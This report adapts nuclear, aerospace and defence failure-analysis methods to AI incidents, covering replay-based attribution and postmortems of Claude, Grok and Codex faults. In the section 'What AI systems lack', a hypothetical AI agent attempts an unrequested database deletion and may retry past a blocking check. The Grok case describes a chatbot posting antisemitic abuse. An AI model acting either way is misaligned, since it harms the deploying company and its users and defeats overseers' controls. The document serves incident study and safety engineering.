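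Some participants also argued that a failure was unlikely to be serious because NASA had no hazard analysis for it. Maggio and colleagues point out that the analysis may be missing because nobody has recognized the danger. In another case, the team found that analysts had left a failure scenario out of the Shuttle's risk model because they judged it too improbable. The anomaly gave them a reason to reconsider it.

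In the last session, the team screened out 70 percent of the anomalies, which makes the procedure practical. Of the rest, 5 percent went on to detailed modelling, down from 20 percent in the earlier sessions. This was partly because NASA had started inspecting and repairing heat-shield damage in orbit, and the team trusted the new control. The team still put those anomalies on the watch list until there was evidence that the control worked. The trials can't show how often the procedure would miss a real precursor, because none of the anomalies went on to cause a disaster.

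### Do small accidents predict large ones?

A simpler approach is to count minor events and assume that major ones rise and fall with them. The best-known version comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and estimated in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor events would reduce major ones in proportion.

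Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived. More recent data don't fit the proportional reading. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by nearly a third between 2011 and 2023, but the rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers in both years. Part of the fall may reflect less complete recording, but the likelier explanation is that minor and fatal injuries have largely different causes. Most minor injuries are cut fingers and sprained backs. Workers tend to die in vehicles, in falls from height or from electrocution, so a campaign for better gloves won't prevent those deaths. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of American electricity companies, now promotes precursor methods aimed specifically at serious injuries and deaths.

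Nuclear data support this. Of the 74 precursors that the NRC identified from 2015 to 2024, Hunter calculates that two accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. Eliminating the mildest half would have barely changed that total. The mix also varies from year to year. Sattison's figures show 6 precursors at 1 in 10,000 or above in 1990, and 11 in the mildest band, below 1 in 100,000. In 1991, when analysts used the same models, there were 14 in the first group and 6 in the second. Numbers this small could differ by chance, but they do not support a fixed ratio.

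Heinrich's idea is partly true. Near misses preceded the Concorde crash of 2000 and the Paddington rail collision in London in 1999, and some of the same events occurred in both the near misses and the accidents. For a given path to an accident, the remaining barriers determine the ratio of minor events to accidents. In the invented plant, about 1,000 losses of outside power would occur for each one that damaged the core, but the generator would also have failed in only about 100 of them. A ratio therefore applies to a single scenario, and combining different scenarios into one ratio for a company hides the dangerous ones.

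### What AI systems lack

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers tries to delete a customer database that nobody asked it to touch, and a permission check blocks it. To rate this near miss as the NRC would, an analyst needs to know what would have happened if the check had failed. Perhaps a second model that reviews the agent's actions would have stopped the deletion, and perhaps the company could have restored the database from a backup. The analyst then needs the probability that each of these barriers fails.

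An analyst studying an AI agent is unlikely to know how often each barrier fails or whether the barriers fail independently. Deployers may not record how often agents attempt forbidden actions, and she can't calculate a failure rate without that count. Any count she does have applies to only one configuration. Dependence is harder to rule out than in a power plant, because the reviewing model may share the agent's misjudgement, or the agent's account may also have permission to delete the backups. Unlike a storm that fails to disable a generator, a blocked agent may also try a different command.

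Many harms from language models don't involve a sequence of engineered barriers. When an assistant mistranslates a hospital leaflet, the last protection may be a pharmacist who happens to ask a question, and no one has measured how often such questions catch the error. The National Academy of Engineering warned in 2004 that it may be impossible to define precursors precisely for new technologies or for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. It also warned that if the reporting threshold is too high, unexpected kinds of event go unreported, and if it is too low, false alarms overwhelm the people who read them.

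Work on the missing models has begun. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses methods from nuclear power and aerospace to guide assessors in tracing paths to harm, estimating bands of likelihood and severity, and documenting their assumptions. This resembles an event tree, but it relies on far more judgement and far less failure data than the NRC has. The method assesses a system's risks in general, and rating a particular near miss would be a further step.

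Meanwhile, an analyst can borrow a shortcut from the NRC, whose staff often dismiss an event by making pessimistic assumptions and finding that the risk is still low. Suppose that, in the database case, logs show that the permission check fails for 1 forbidden deletion in 100, and nothing is known about the reviewing model or the backups. The analyst assumes that both always fail. If the company's agents attempt 50 such deletions a month, it should expect to lose a database about every two months, which is unacceptable. The company must test the other barriers or stop giving agents that access. If agents make one attempt a year, the company should expect one loss in a century under the same assumptions, and the analyst can reasonably turn to something else, as long as a blocked agent doesn't keep trying.

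An engineer can use NASA's screening questions without estimating probabilities. She can ask whether the same cause would defeat both the permission check and the reviewer, and whether the agent could do the same thing to something more valuable. She should not accept "it has never deleted anything yet" as an answer.

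## Investigating a failure and confirming the correction: defence and aerospace

Once engineers decide that an anomaly deserves attention, they have to find its cause, correct it and check that the correction works. Defence contractors do this with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The US Navy set out the procedure in 1985 in a short standard, MIL-STD-2155. EverySpec's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995) records that the handbook MIL-HDBK-2155 replaced it in December 1995. The standards seller Intertek Inform lists the handbook as current after a July 2019 review.

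### From failure report to closed report

The Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992) explains each step of the procedure. In an invented example, a company is testing a hoist that helicopter crews will use to lift people from the sea. In a cold-weather test, the brake lets a dummy slip two metres before it holds.

1. Report. The tester records which hoist failed, the symptom, the test conditions, any reading from the hoist's built-in self-test, and how many hours the hoist had run. She gives the report a reference number, which everyone uses on later records. A fuller form, PPI's *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report*, also asks for a part's maker and date code, which helps engineers spot a bad production batch.
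2. Verify. The engineers confirm the failure by making it happen again or by finding physical evidence, such as leaked fluid. They cool the hoist, and the brake slips again. They then fit a new brake, which holds, and test the old one separately, which slips. Each time they trace the fault to a smaller assembly, they have to verify it again.
3. Analyse. They search earlier reports and find two more slips, both in winter. When they take the brake apart, they find that its grease thickens in the cold and slows the spring that closes it. Until they finish, the brake carries a tag so that nobody cleans, opens or scraps it.
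4. Decide. The company chooses a grease that stays soft at low temperatures and adds a cold test to its factory checks. If it had decided to change nothing, it would have had to record why.
5. Implement. Engineers put the new grease into the development hoists first.
6. Confirm. They repeat the cold test on those hoists. If the brakes hold, the company changes the production hoists too.
7. Close. The final record gives the cause, the correction and how well the correction worked.

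A report normally closes when the responsible people formally agree that the correction is adequate. If the engineers can't find a correction, the quality engineer and the project engineer may still close the report with the agreement of both their managers. They judge mainly whether the investigation was thorough. If the same failure recurs, the company should be able to reopen the report.

Very expensive or complex programmes may add a failure review board to oversee the process. AIAA's *Performance-Based Failure Review Board (FRB) Requirements* (2009), an American aerospace standard, describes the board as a group from different parts of the project with enough authority to make sure engineers find root causes and correct them promptly. On a small project, one person may do the job. The guidelines from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, *GSFC-HDBK-8700*, cover a board's work from the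 unexpected event, through finding its cause, to a decision about the risk. They advise that a typical board can skip many of the formalities.

### Failure records and hazard records

The hoist company also needs a hazard tracking system, because many failures endanger nobody and some hazards involve no failed part. If the paint blisters in a salt-spray test, the company has a failure to correct but probably no hazard. But a helicopter builds up static electricity in flight, and the hook can shock the first person who touches it even when every part is working. The slipping brake is both a failure and a hazard, so it belongs in both records.

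The US Department of Defense requires every hazard tracking system under MIL-STD-882E to hold at least the entries in this table. Both the contractor and the government must have access to the system.

| Required entry | Hoist brake (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Brake does not hold a suspended person |
| Associated accidents | Fall into the sea or onto a deck |
| Initial, target and event risk | High; Medium; Serious for this winter's sea trials |
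| Risk controls identified | New grease; second brake; ban on lifts below −15 °C |
| Risk controls selected | New grease; ban until every hoist has it |
| Status | Open |
| Verification of risk reduction | 60 cold lifts with the new grease, no slips |
| Risk acceptances | Name, date and risk level for each decision |

The initial risk is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a baseline. The target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. The event risk applies to one configuration during one activity, such as a trial or the first delivery to users, so a single hazard can need several acceptance decisions.

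The minimum list has no entry for the cause, which is the main thing a failure investigation finds. The cause, the affected subsystem, the related requirements and the people responsible for acting are in a longer list that applies only if the contract calls for it. A company that kept only the minimum would have no obvious place to record a cause such as grease thickening in the cold.

The Navy's procedure covers failures during manufacturing, inspection and testing, while MIL-STD-882E also applies after delivery. Section 4.3.7 of the standard requires the responsible authority to accept a revised risk, and it lists mishap reports, user feedback and experience with similar systems as evidence that may reveal a new hazard or change a known risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The government keeps the configuration and documents behind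 each acceptance for the life of the system, so a later investigator can check what was accepted.

Section 4.3.8 makes the programme office responsible for keeping the hazard records up to date throughout the system's life. The office must consider accident data and any changes in users, missions, hardware, software and connections to other systems. The people who manage risk need to learn of these changes, for example by taking part in decisions about the system's configuration.

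Suppose navy crews report two slips during winter rescues. If the programme now judges such accidents Occasional instead of Remote, the risk rises from Serious to High. Someone with the authority to accept a High risk must decide whether crews can keep using the hoist while the company replaces the grease. The failure investigators can't make that decision, because their job is to find and correct the cause. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the Navy's procedure calls for coordination between failure reporting and system safety. In practice, someone has to check which hazards each failure report affects.

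### The Patriot failure at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that 97 people were wounded and that no Patriot missiles were fired. A Patriot battery (a unit with a radar, a control station and launchers) protecting the nearby air base had failed to track the Scud. The US General Accounting Office's investigation, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to a timing error in the software.

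When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and examined only that region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second and had to convert this count to seconds for the calculation. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the digits that did not fit. The error was only about a ten-millionth of a second per count, but it accumulated for as long as the system stayed on.

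| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials said the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

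The error had mattered little in the use the designers expected. They had built the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected crews to move it often, so that it would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, crews left it in fixed positions and used it against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. This change in use made the existing software error dangerous.

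The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The Israelis had collected the data with recorders attached to their batteries. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly.

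The project office confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, five days after the data arrived. But the software had to be delivered to batteries in a war zone, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The delay mattered much less than the lack of an interim measure. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so crews could have avoided the problem by restarting every few hours, but they needed to know how often to do it. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so a 20 percent shift after 8 hours meant a 50 percent shift after 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation from the Israeli data. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews didn't run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

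On 21 February, the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was on its way. It did not specify how long was too long, because officials presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to stop tracking. The battery at Dhahran had started its last continuous run by that day.

The office carried out the first four FRACAS steps well. It received a report, verified it, found the cause and chose a correction. The process failed at implementation and because of a wrong assumption about how crews used the system. A hazard record would have prompted different questions from a failure report, such as how long batteries in Saudi Arabia ran, how large the risk was until the software arrived, and who accepted it. GAO's account does not mention anyone formally accepting that risk.

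It would be a mistake to leave missed interceptions out of a defensive system's hazard analysis, because people sleep in barracks partly on the assumption that the system works. Even so, this kind of fault might not have entered a hazard record. MIL-STD-882E, which dates from two decades later, defines a mishap as an event resulting in unintentional death or damage, and Iraq fired the Scud on purpose. A strict reader could therefore treat a missed interception as a problem of effectiveness and leave it to other engineers. No one can know whether a correctly timed Patriot would have destroyed the Scud. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to check that long operation did not cause other problems.

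### Where investigations break down

An investigation can stop early, at verification, because some failures don't recur when engineers try to reproduce them. Such failures are common enough that *MIL-STD-2165*, a military standard on making equipment testable, gives them an abbreviation, CND, for "cannot duplicate". If the hoist brake slips in 1 cold lift out of 20, engineers who try ten cold lifts have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no slip. They need 59 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The same calculation applies to checking the correction. Ten successful cold lifts with new grease prove little, because the old grease would probably have produced the same result.

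The Patriot's timing error could easily have become such a case. If a technician had restarted a battery before testing it, the clock error would have cleared, and after an hour's running the gate would have shifted by only 7 metres. The technician could then have truthfully reported finding nothing wrong. The report therefore has to record the operating time. Language model failures are even harder to reproduce, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

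A failure that nobody can reproduce can still be evidence about a hazard, because MIL-STD-882E allows user feedback to change a risk estimate without laboratory confirmation. The investigator should record how many times she tried to reproduce the failure and under what conditions, and keep the suspect part. For example, if a second crew later reports a brake slipping in the cold, she will have both reports and the first brake to examine.

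Some failure reports are closed before anything has changed in the field. The Reliability Analysis Center considers a report closed when engineers have identified a sound correction and planned how to implement it. It also wants the final record to describe how effective the correction was, which nobody can know until the equipment has it. Under the Center's definition of closure, the Army could have closed the Patriot report on 16 February, nine days before the attack. Requiring evidence of effectiveness would have kept the report open until the batteries had the new software and someone had checked that it worked after a long run. Even complete installation doesn't show that a correction works, since Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after every car had the fix. A company can avoid this confusion by recording separately when it chose the correction, when the last unit received it and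 when field data showed that it worked.

Backlogs are a slower problem. If a programme receives 40 failure reports a month and its engineers can close 35, 60 reports are waiting after a year. Once 210 are waiting, a new report waits six months if the engineers take them in order. The Reliability Analysis Center warns that a large programme can produce enough data to overwhelm its managers, and suggests a monthly summary of the ten most significant failures. This helps, but the failure ranked eleventh may wait indefinitely, so the ranking method matters a great deal. The first brake slip injured nobody and cost little to repair, so it would rank low on cost and frequency, but it would rank high if someone checked the hazard record first.

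The Center also accepts that no programme has the resources to investigate every failure fully, and it advises contractors to adapt the procedure to how critical the equipment is. That is sensible, but a programme should decide deliberately which failures to leave uninvestigated, rather than skip those it never reached in the queue.

Blame can distort the findings. At closure, someone classifies each failure as chargeable or nonchargeable. In reliability testing, a chargeable failure counts against the contractor's results, so the contractor has a reason to argue that the tester overloaded the hoist. The tester may well have done so, but rescue crews will probably overload it too, and classifying the failure as nonchargeable won't protect the person on the cable. For the most serious accidents, the Department of Defense asks programme offices to recommend changes to equipment, especially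 ones that reduce human error, which keeps the investigation focused on what the designers can improve. Investigators at Dhahran could easily have blamed the crew for running its Patriot battery for four days, but nobody had told the crew the limit.

### Revisions to the standard and a proposed AI programme

MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012, and work on its replacement has been slow. In February 2021, defence officials decided to set up a joint working group on system safety standards. By 2023 the plan was to identify gaps, choose priorities and draft a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, according to a presentation published by the National Defense Industrial Association. In September 2023 the Air Force, which maintains the standard, issued an amendment, Change 1. The current text, as reproduced by AcqNotes, refers readers to a series of acquisition instructions for who may accept a risk, whereas the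 2012 text named a single instruction.

A 2024 presentation, also from NDIA, reported 62 gaps and six meetings between August and October to review them. If the working group recommended a revision and the officials above it approved, the Air Force would publish MIL-STD-882F in stages and then decide what to leave for 882G. No new edition had appeared by mid-2026. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed Change 1 as the latest version in June, and a Department of the Air Force supplement of 1 May still cited MIL-STD-882E. So 882E's rule against basing software failure probabilities on historical data still applies to programmes that buy AI systems.

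Congress has meanwhile considered a separate reporting system for AI. On 27 May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee released a draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Section 1501 would create a Department of Defense programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called it the first of its kind and wrote that it would cover reporting, tracking, analysis and remediation. The programme would also protect people who disclose problems, which could reduce the fear of blame. Wiley found the other details vague.

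In early June the programme was still a proposal, and its later progress is unclear. The full committee, both chambers and the president would have to approve it, and the text could be changed or dropped at any stage. Congress has usually completed this act in December in recent years, so the outcome may not be known until then. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656 (text on govinfo), is aimed at contractors that develop or supply frontier AI models for the Department, and defines which incidents it covers. According to the advocacy group ARI, an earlier defence authorisation act already calls for an AI security framework that includes incident reporting, but that framework mainly addresses tampering, theft and the supply chain.

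The House proposal covers several of the same steps as FRACAS. To work as well as a failure reporting system for hardware, it would also have to specify who must correct a fault in a contractor-owned model, who accepts the risk until the fault is corrected, and who may close the report.

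## Attributing an AI incident to the model, the version, the prompt or the surrounding system

In the translation example, a nurse's report led the company to find 31 conversations in which its assistant reversed a medical instruction. The company can now define and count the failure, but it doesn't know which part of its system drops the word "not". When a hoist brake slipped, engineers could open it and find thick grease, but a language model has no such part to open. Attribution therefore depends mostly on changing something and running the system again.

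### The layers behind one output

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and fine-tuning adjusts them afterwards for a narrower purpose. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. The serving software runs the model on the provider's computers. A system prompt contains standing instructions placed before every conversation. The model may also receive retrieved documents, stored notes from earlier conversations, and results from tools. Any of these layers could drop the "not", and so could the user or the person who acts on the answer.

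| Layer | How it could reverse the warning (invented) | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training included few texts in that language | Exact model version, not a name that moves to each new release |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training rewarded short answers | Identifier of the tuned version and of its training data |
| Sampling settings | A high randomness setting lets in an unlikely word | Every setting, including reasoning effort, and the random seed if there is one |
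| Serving software | A server miscalculates the probabilities | Software build, hardware type, server and active feature switches |
| System prompt | A new line asks for short, simple sentences | Full text, or a version number that leads to it |
| Retrieved documents | A glossary contains a wrong entry | The text as retrieved, because the page may change |
| Memory | A summary of the earlier conversation left out the warning | The stored text that the model received |
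| Tools | The program that reads the PDF skips bold words | Each call, its result and the tool's version |
| User input | The photo of the leaflet cuts off a line | The whole input, with attachments |
| Human use | The carer follows the leaflet for a different drug | What the person did next, usually from an interview |

Most of these records take little effort to keep but cannot be reconstructed later. OpenAI ran into this problem in October 2025, when users complained that Codex, its programming agent, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team rebuilt its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn software on for some users, because each one was another possible cause. It moved all OpenAI employees to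 the setup customers used.

Full logs of medical conversations are sensitive, so a company might keep them only briefly unless someone complains. The provider and the deployer also usually hold different parts of the record.

### Replaying a case and swapping layers

The investigation has five steps.

1. Preserve the evidence. The analyst copies the conversation and everything in the table's last column before routine deletion removes it. She also asks the provider to keep the old model version available.
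2. Fix the configuration. She rebuilds the exact combination that was in force and stops anyone from updating it during the tests.
3. Replay many times. She runs the unchanged case first. If the failure never appears, the rebuilt system may lack whatever caused it, or she may not have run it often enough.
4. Swap one layer at a time. She restores the old prompt and leaves everything else alone, then puts the new prompt back and restores the old model. If the failure rate falls sharply, the layer she swapped contributes to the failure.
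5. Test combinations. Some failures need two changes at once, which single swaps can detect but not fully explain.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten layers with two versions each give 1,024 combinations, or about half a million runs at 500 replays per combination. The analyst starts with the layers that changed shortly before the first known case, then combines those that affected the failure rate. She should run the arms in mixed order over the same hours. If she tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a server update on Monday night could look like an effect of the prompt. The reviewers who judge the translations shouldn't know which arm each one came from.

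### An example with 500 replays per arm

Suppose the company introduced a new prompt and a new model in the same week. The analyst translates the leaflet from the nurse's report 500 times under each of three test conditions (all figures are invented).

| Prompt | Model | Reversed warnings in 500 replays | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 15 | 3.0% |
| Old | New | 2 | 0.4% |
| New | Old | 14 | 2.8% |
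| Old | Old | not run | unknown |

The results are good evidence that the new prompt raises the failure rate on this leaflet. If the two prompts were equally likely to fail with the new model, a gap as wide as 15 to 2 would appear only about twice in 1,000 such experiments. The new model isn't necessary for the failure, because the new prompt does almost as badly with the old model. The company can restore the old prompt immediately.

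But restoring the old prompt doesn't remove the hazard. Two failures in 500 would still mean about 40 reversed warnings in 10,000 translations of this leaflet. The failure rate could be higher or lower for other leaflets.

The results don't rule out the model as a cause either. With samples of this size, the change of model could have raised the failure rate by about two percentage points or lowered it by nearly as much. Both models may also share a tendency to drop the "not" when asked for short sentences, which a third model might lack. The analyst still doesn't know which line of the prompt is responsible, and without the fourth arm she can't tell whether the old system was already failing.

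The new prompt probably caused the wrong translation for the patient who fell ill, but she cannot be certain of that either. If the replays resemble the original conversation, about 2 of every 15 failures under the new prompt would have happened under the old one too, and this failure could be one of them.

Suppose instead that the third arm had failed only twice. Restoring either the old prompt or the old model would then have removed most failures, so the prompt team and the model team could each use a valid experiment to blame the other's change. The correct entry in the hazard log would be the combination of the new prompt and the new model.

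### Why identical replays give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the serving software usually picks one partly at random. The same leaflet can therefore come out right 99 times and wrong once. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero should make the software always choose the most probable word, but small differences in arithmetic between chips can still change which word that is.

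The calculation for the hoist brake's cold lifts applies here too. If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 500 replays give only a 39 percent chance of seeing it. The number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, or about 3,000 in this case.

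This is enough to see the failure once, but comparing two configurations takes far more replays. The analyst would need nearly 50,000 with each configuration to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a correction had halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. She can often manage with fewer by finding a version of the input that fails more often, such as a longer leaflet, and running the swaps on that. She then has to estimate the rate in real use separately.

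Agents are harder to replay because one run may contain dozens of steps. According to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), rerunning a whole task is expensive, and the results are hard to interpret because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. It is better to restore the agent to its state just before the suspect step and continue from there.

An attempt to restore an earlier point in a run exactly can fail without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time,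 and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position as well, every copy matched the original.

The final scores were the same in all cases, so checking only the outcome would have missed the mismatch. The experiment used no language model, and nobody knows how much such errors would change a model's behaviour. Still, the mismatch is a good reason to compare an unchanged replay with the original run before comparing replays with each other. Companies that rent a model over the internet may be unable to replay it exactly, but they can still compare failure rates over many runs.

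### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults, all in the serving layer.

| Fault | Introduced | Known reach | Correction |
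|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix released from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers favoured out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; share not given | Rolled back 2 September |
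| A bug in the software that prepares code for the chips sometimes removed the likeliest word from consideration | 25 or 26 August | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests; share not given | Haiku 3.5 rolled back 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September |

The first fault reached more people than the share of misrouted requests suggests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there. Misrouted requests were much rarer on other companies' services, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's. The rise to 16 percent followed a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work between servers. Complaints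 jumped that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the servers occasionally dropped the most probable word at zero temperature. The following August, they rewrote the code and deleted the workaround, believing they had removed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper bug, whose effects varied with which operations ran before or after it and even with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway, which was sensible because the bug was so erratic.

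Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that scores the final answer. The results were also noisy, and the company admits it relied on them too heavily. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

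Comparing complaints by server type would have found the first fault much faster than replaying the requests behind them, provided the log recorded the server. The fault sent only 0.8 percent of requests to the wrong servers, so an engineer who sent the same request 500 times through the ordinary service would have reached those servers only about four times. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

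Nobody outside the company can check its claim that the weights stayed the same. The details fit that claim, though, because the same models did better or worse depending on which servers and platform handled the request.

### Grok's abusive posts, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company changed the code that supplies Grok's instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the change restored outdated instructions. They were live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot.

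To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing or changing parts of the instructions and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. According to the company's explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, three lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to set aside its values in order to be engaging. The lines instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to understand a post's tone and language and reflect them in its reply, and to write engaging, human-sounding replies. xAI removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt.

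This is the layer-swapping procedure, and it supports the claim that the three lines triggered the posts. But xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech quotes it. Testing that much stronger claim requires swapping the model instead, by giving other models the same lines and threads. If they declined to join in, Grok's training would be a contributing cause, just as the two translation models may share a weakness that the new prompt brings out.

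Outsiders can't run that test properly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation flimsy and notes that the company publishes its system prompts but little about its training data or alignment methods.

The prompt layer contained a second possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI added a public instruction over the July 4 weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She thinks that training and the material Grok collects probably played a role too. According to The Decoder, xAI's revised prompt still encouraged such claims if evidence supported them. If the abuse stopped while that instruction remained, the instruction alone wasn't enough to cause it, but it may have made the other three more dangerous.

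The incident then contributed to a later one. Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI's explanation, which Willison also quotes, attributes the behavior to the search results, and the company changed the prompt to address it. In the terms of the table above, the cause was in the retrieved documents and the correction was in the system prompt.

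### Post-mortems from 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
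- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, this reduced the quality of its code, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days later.

The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce, and confirming the cause took more than a week. This is a strong argument for OpenAI's rule that staff should use the same version as customers, and Anthropic now intends to have more of its staff do so.

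The length limit in the system prompt had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic's engineers found its effect by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models. If they had repeated only the original evaluations, the limit would probably have looked harmless again.

A behavior can be blamed on a prompt even though it has spread into the model's weights, as an OpenAI investigation shows. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Responses in that personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

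OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but during training, mentions of goblins had also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. Engineers found that the reward for a nerdy style had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined. Later training reused some of those answers. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

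The goblin habit is harmless, but a model could pick up a dangerous one the same way. A test that only removed the prompt would have shown a steep fall in goblins, suggesting that the prompt fully explained the habit. The engineers learned more by tracking the habit with and without the prompt throughout training, which only the provider can do.

Some investigations find no main cause. The Codex team's 2025 inquiry concluded that several small problems, such as slightly worse results on old hardware and a bug affecting under 0.25 percent of sessions, had combined with changes in how people used the product. That may be right, but it is hard to know when such a search is complete. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, later traced a slowdown to a Codex version released on 1 October 2025, four weeks before the team published its findings. He reported it with a reproduction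 in January 2026. This is his own account, and it doesn't show how many of the original complaints the fault explains.

### Automatic attribution in systems of several agents

When several agents work on a task, the investigator also has to find which agent went wrong and at which step. Reading the logs is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this, Who&When, from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. They define a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and if a run has several, they choose the earliest.

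"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" tested automated methods for finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure in a multi-agent system. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. On the shorter logs, a model that read the whole log at once did worse at finding the step than random guessing. Accuracy fell towards zero on logs of about 100 steps. The three experts who labelled the logs by hand spent 84 hours on the work and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own first answers.

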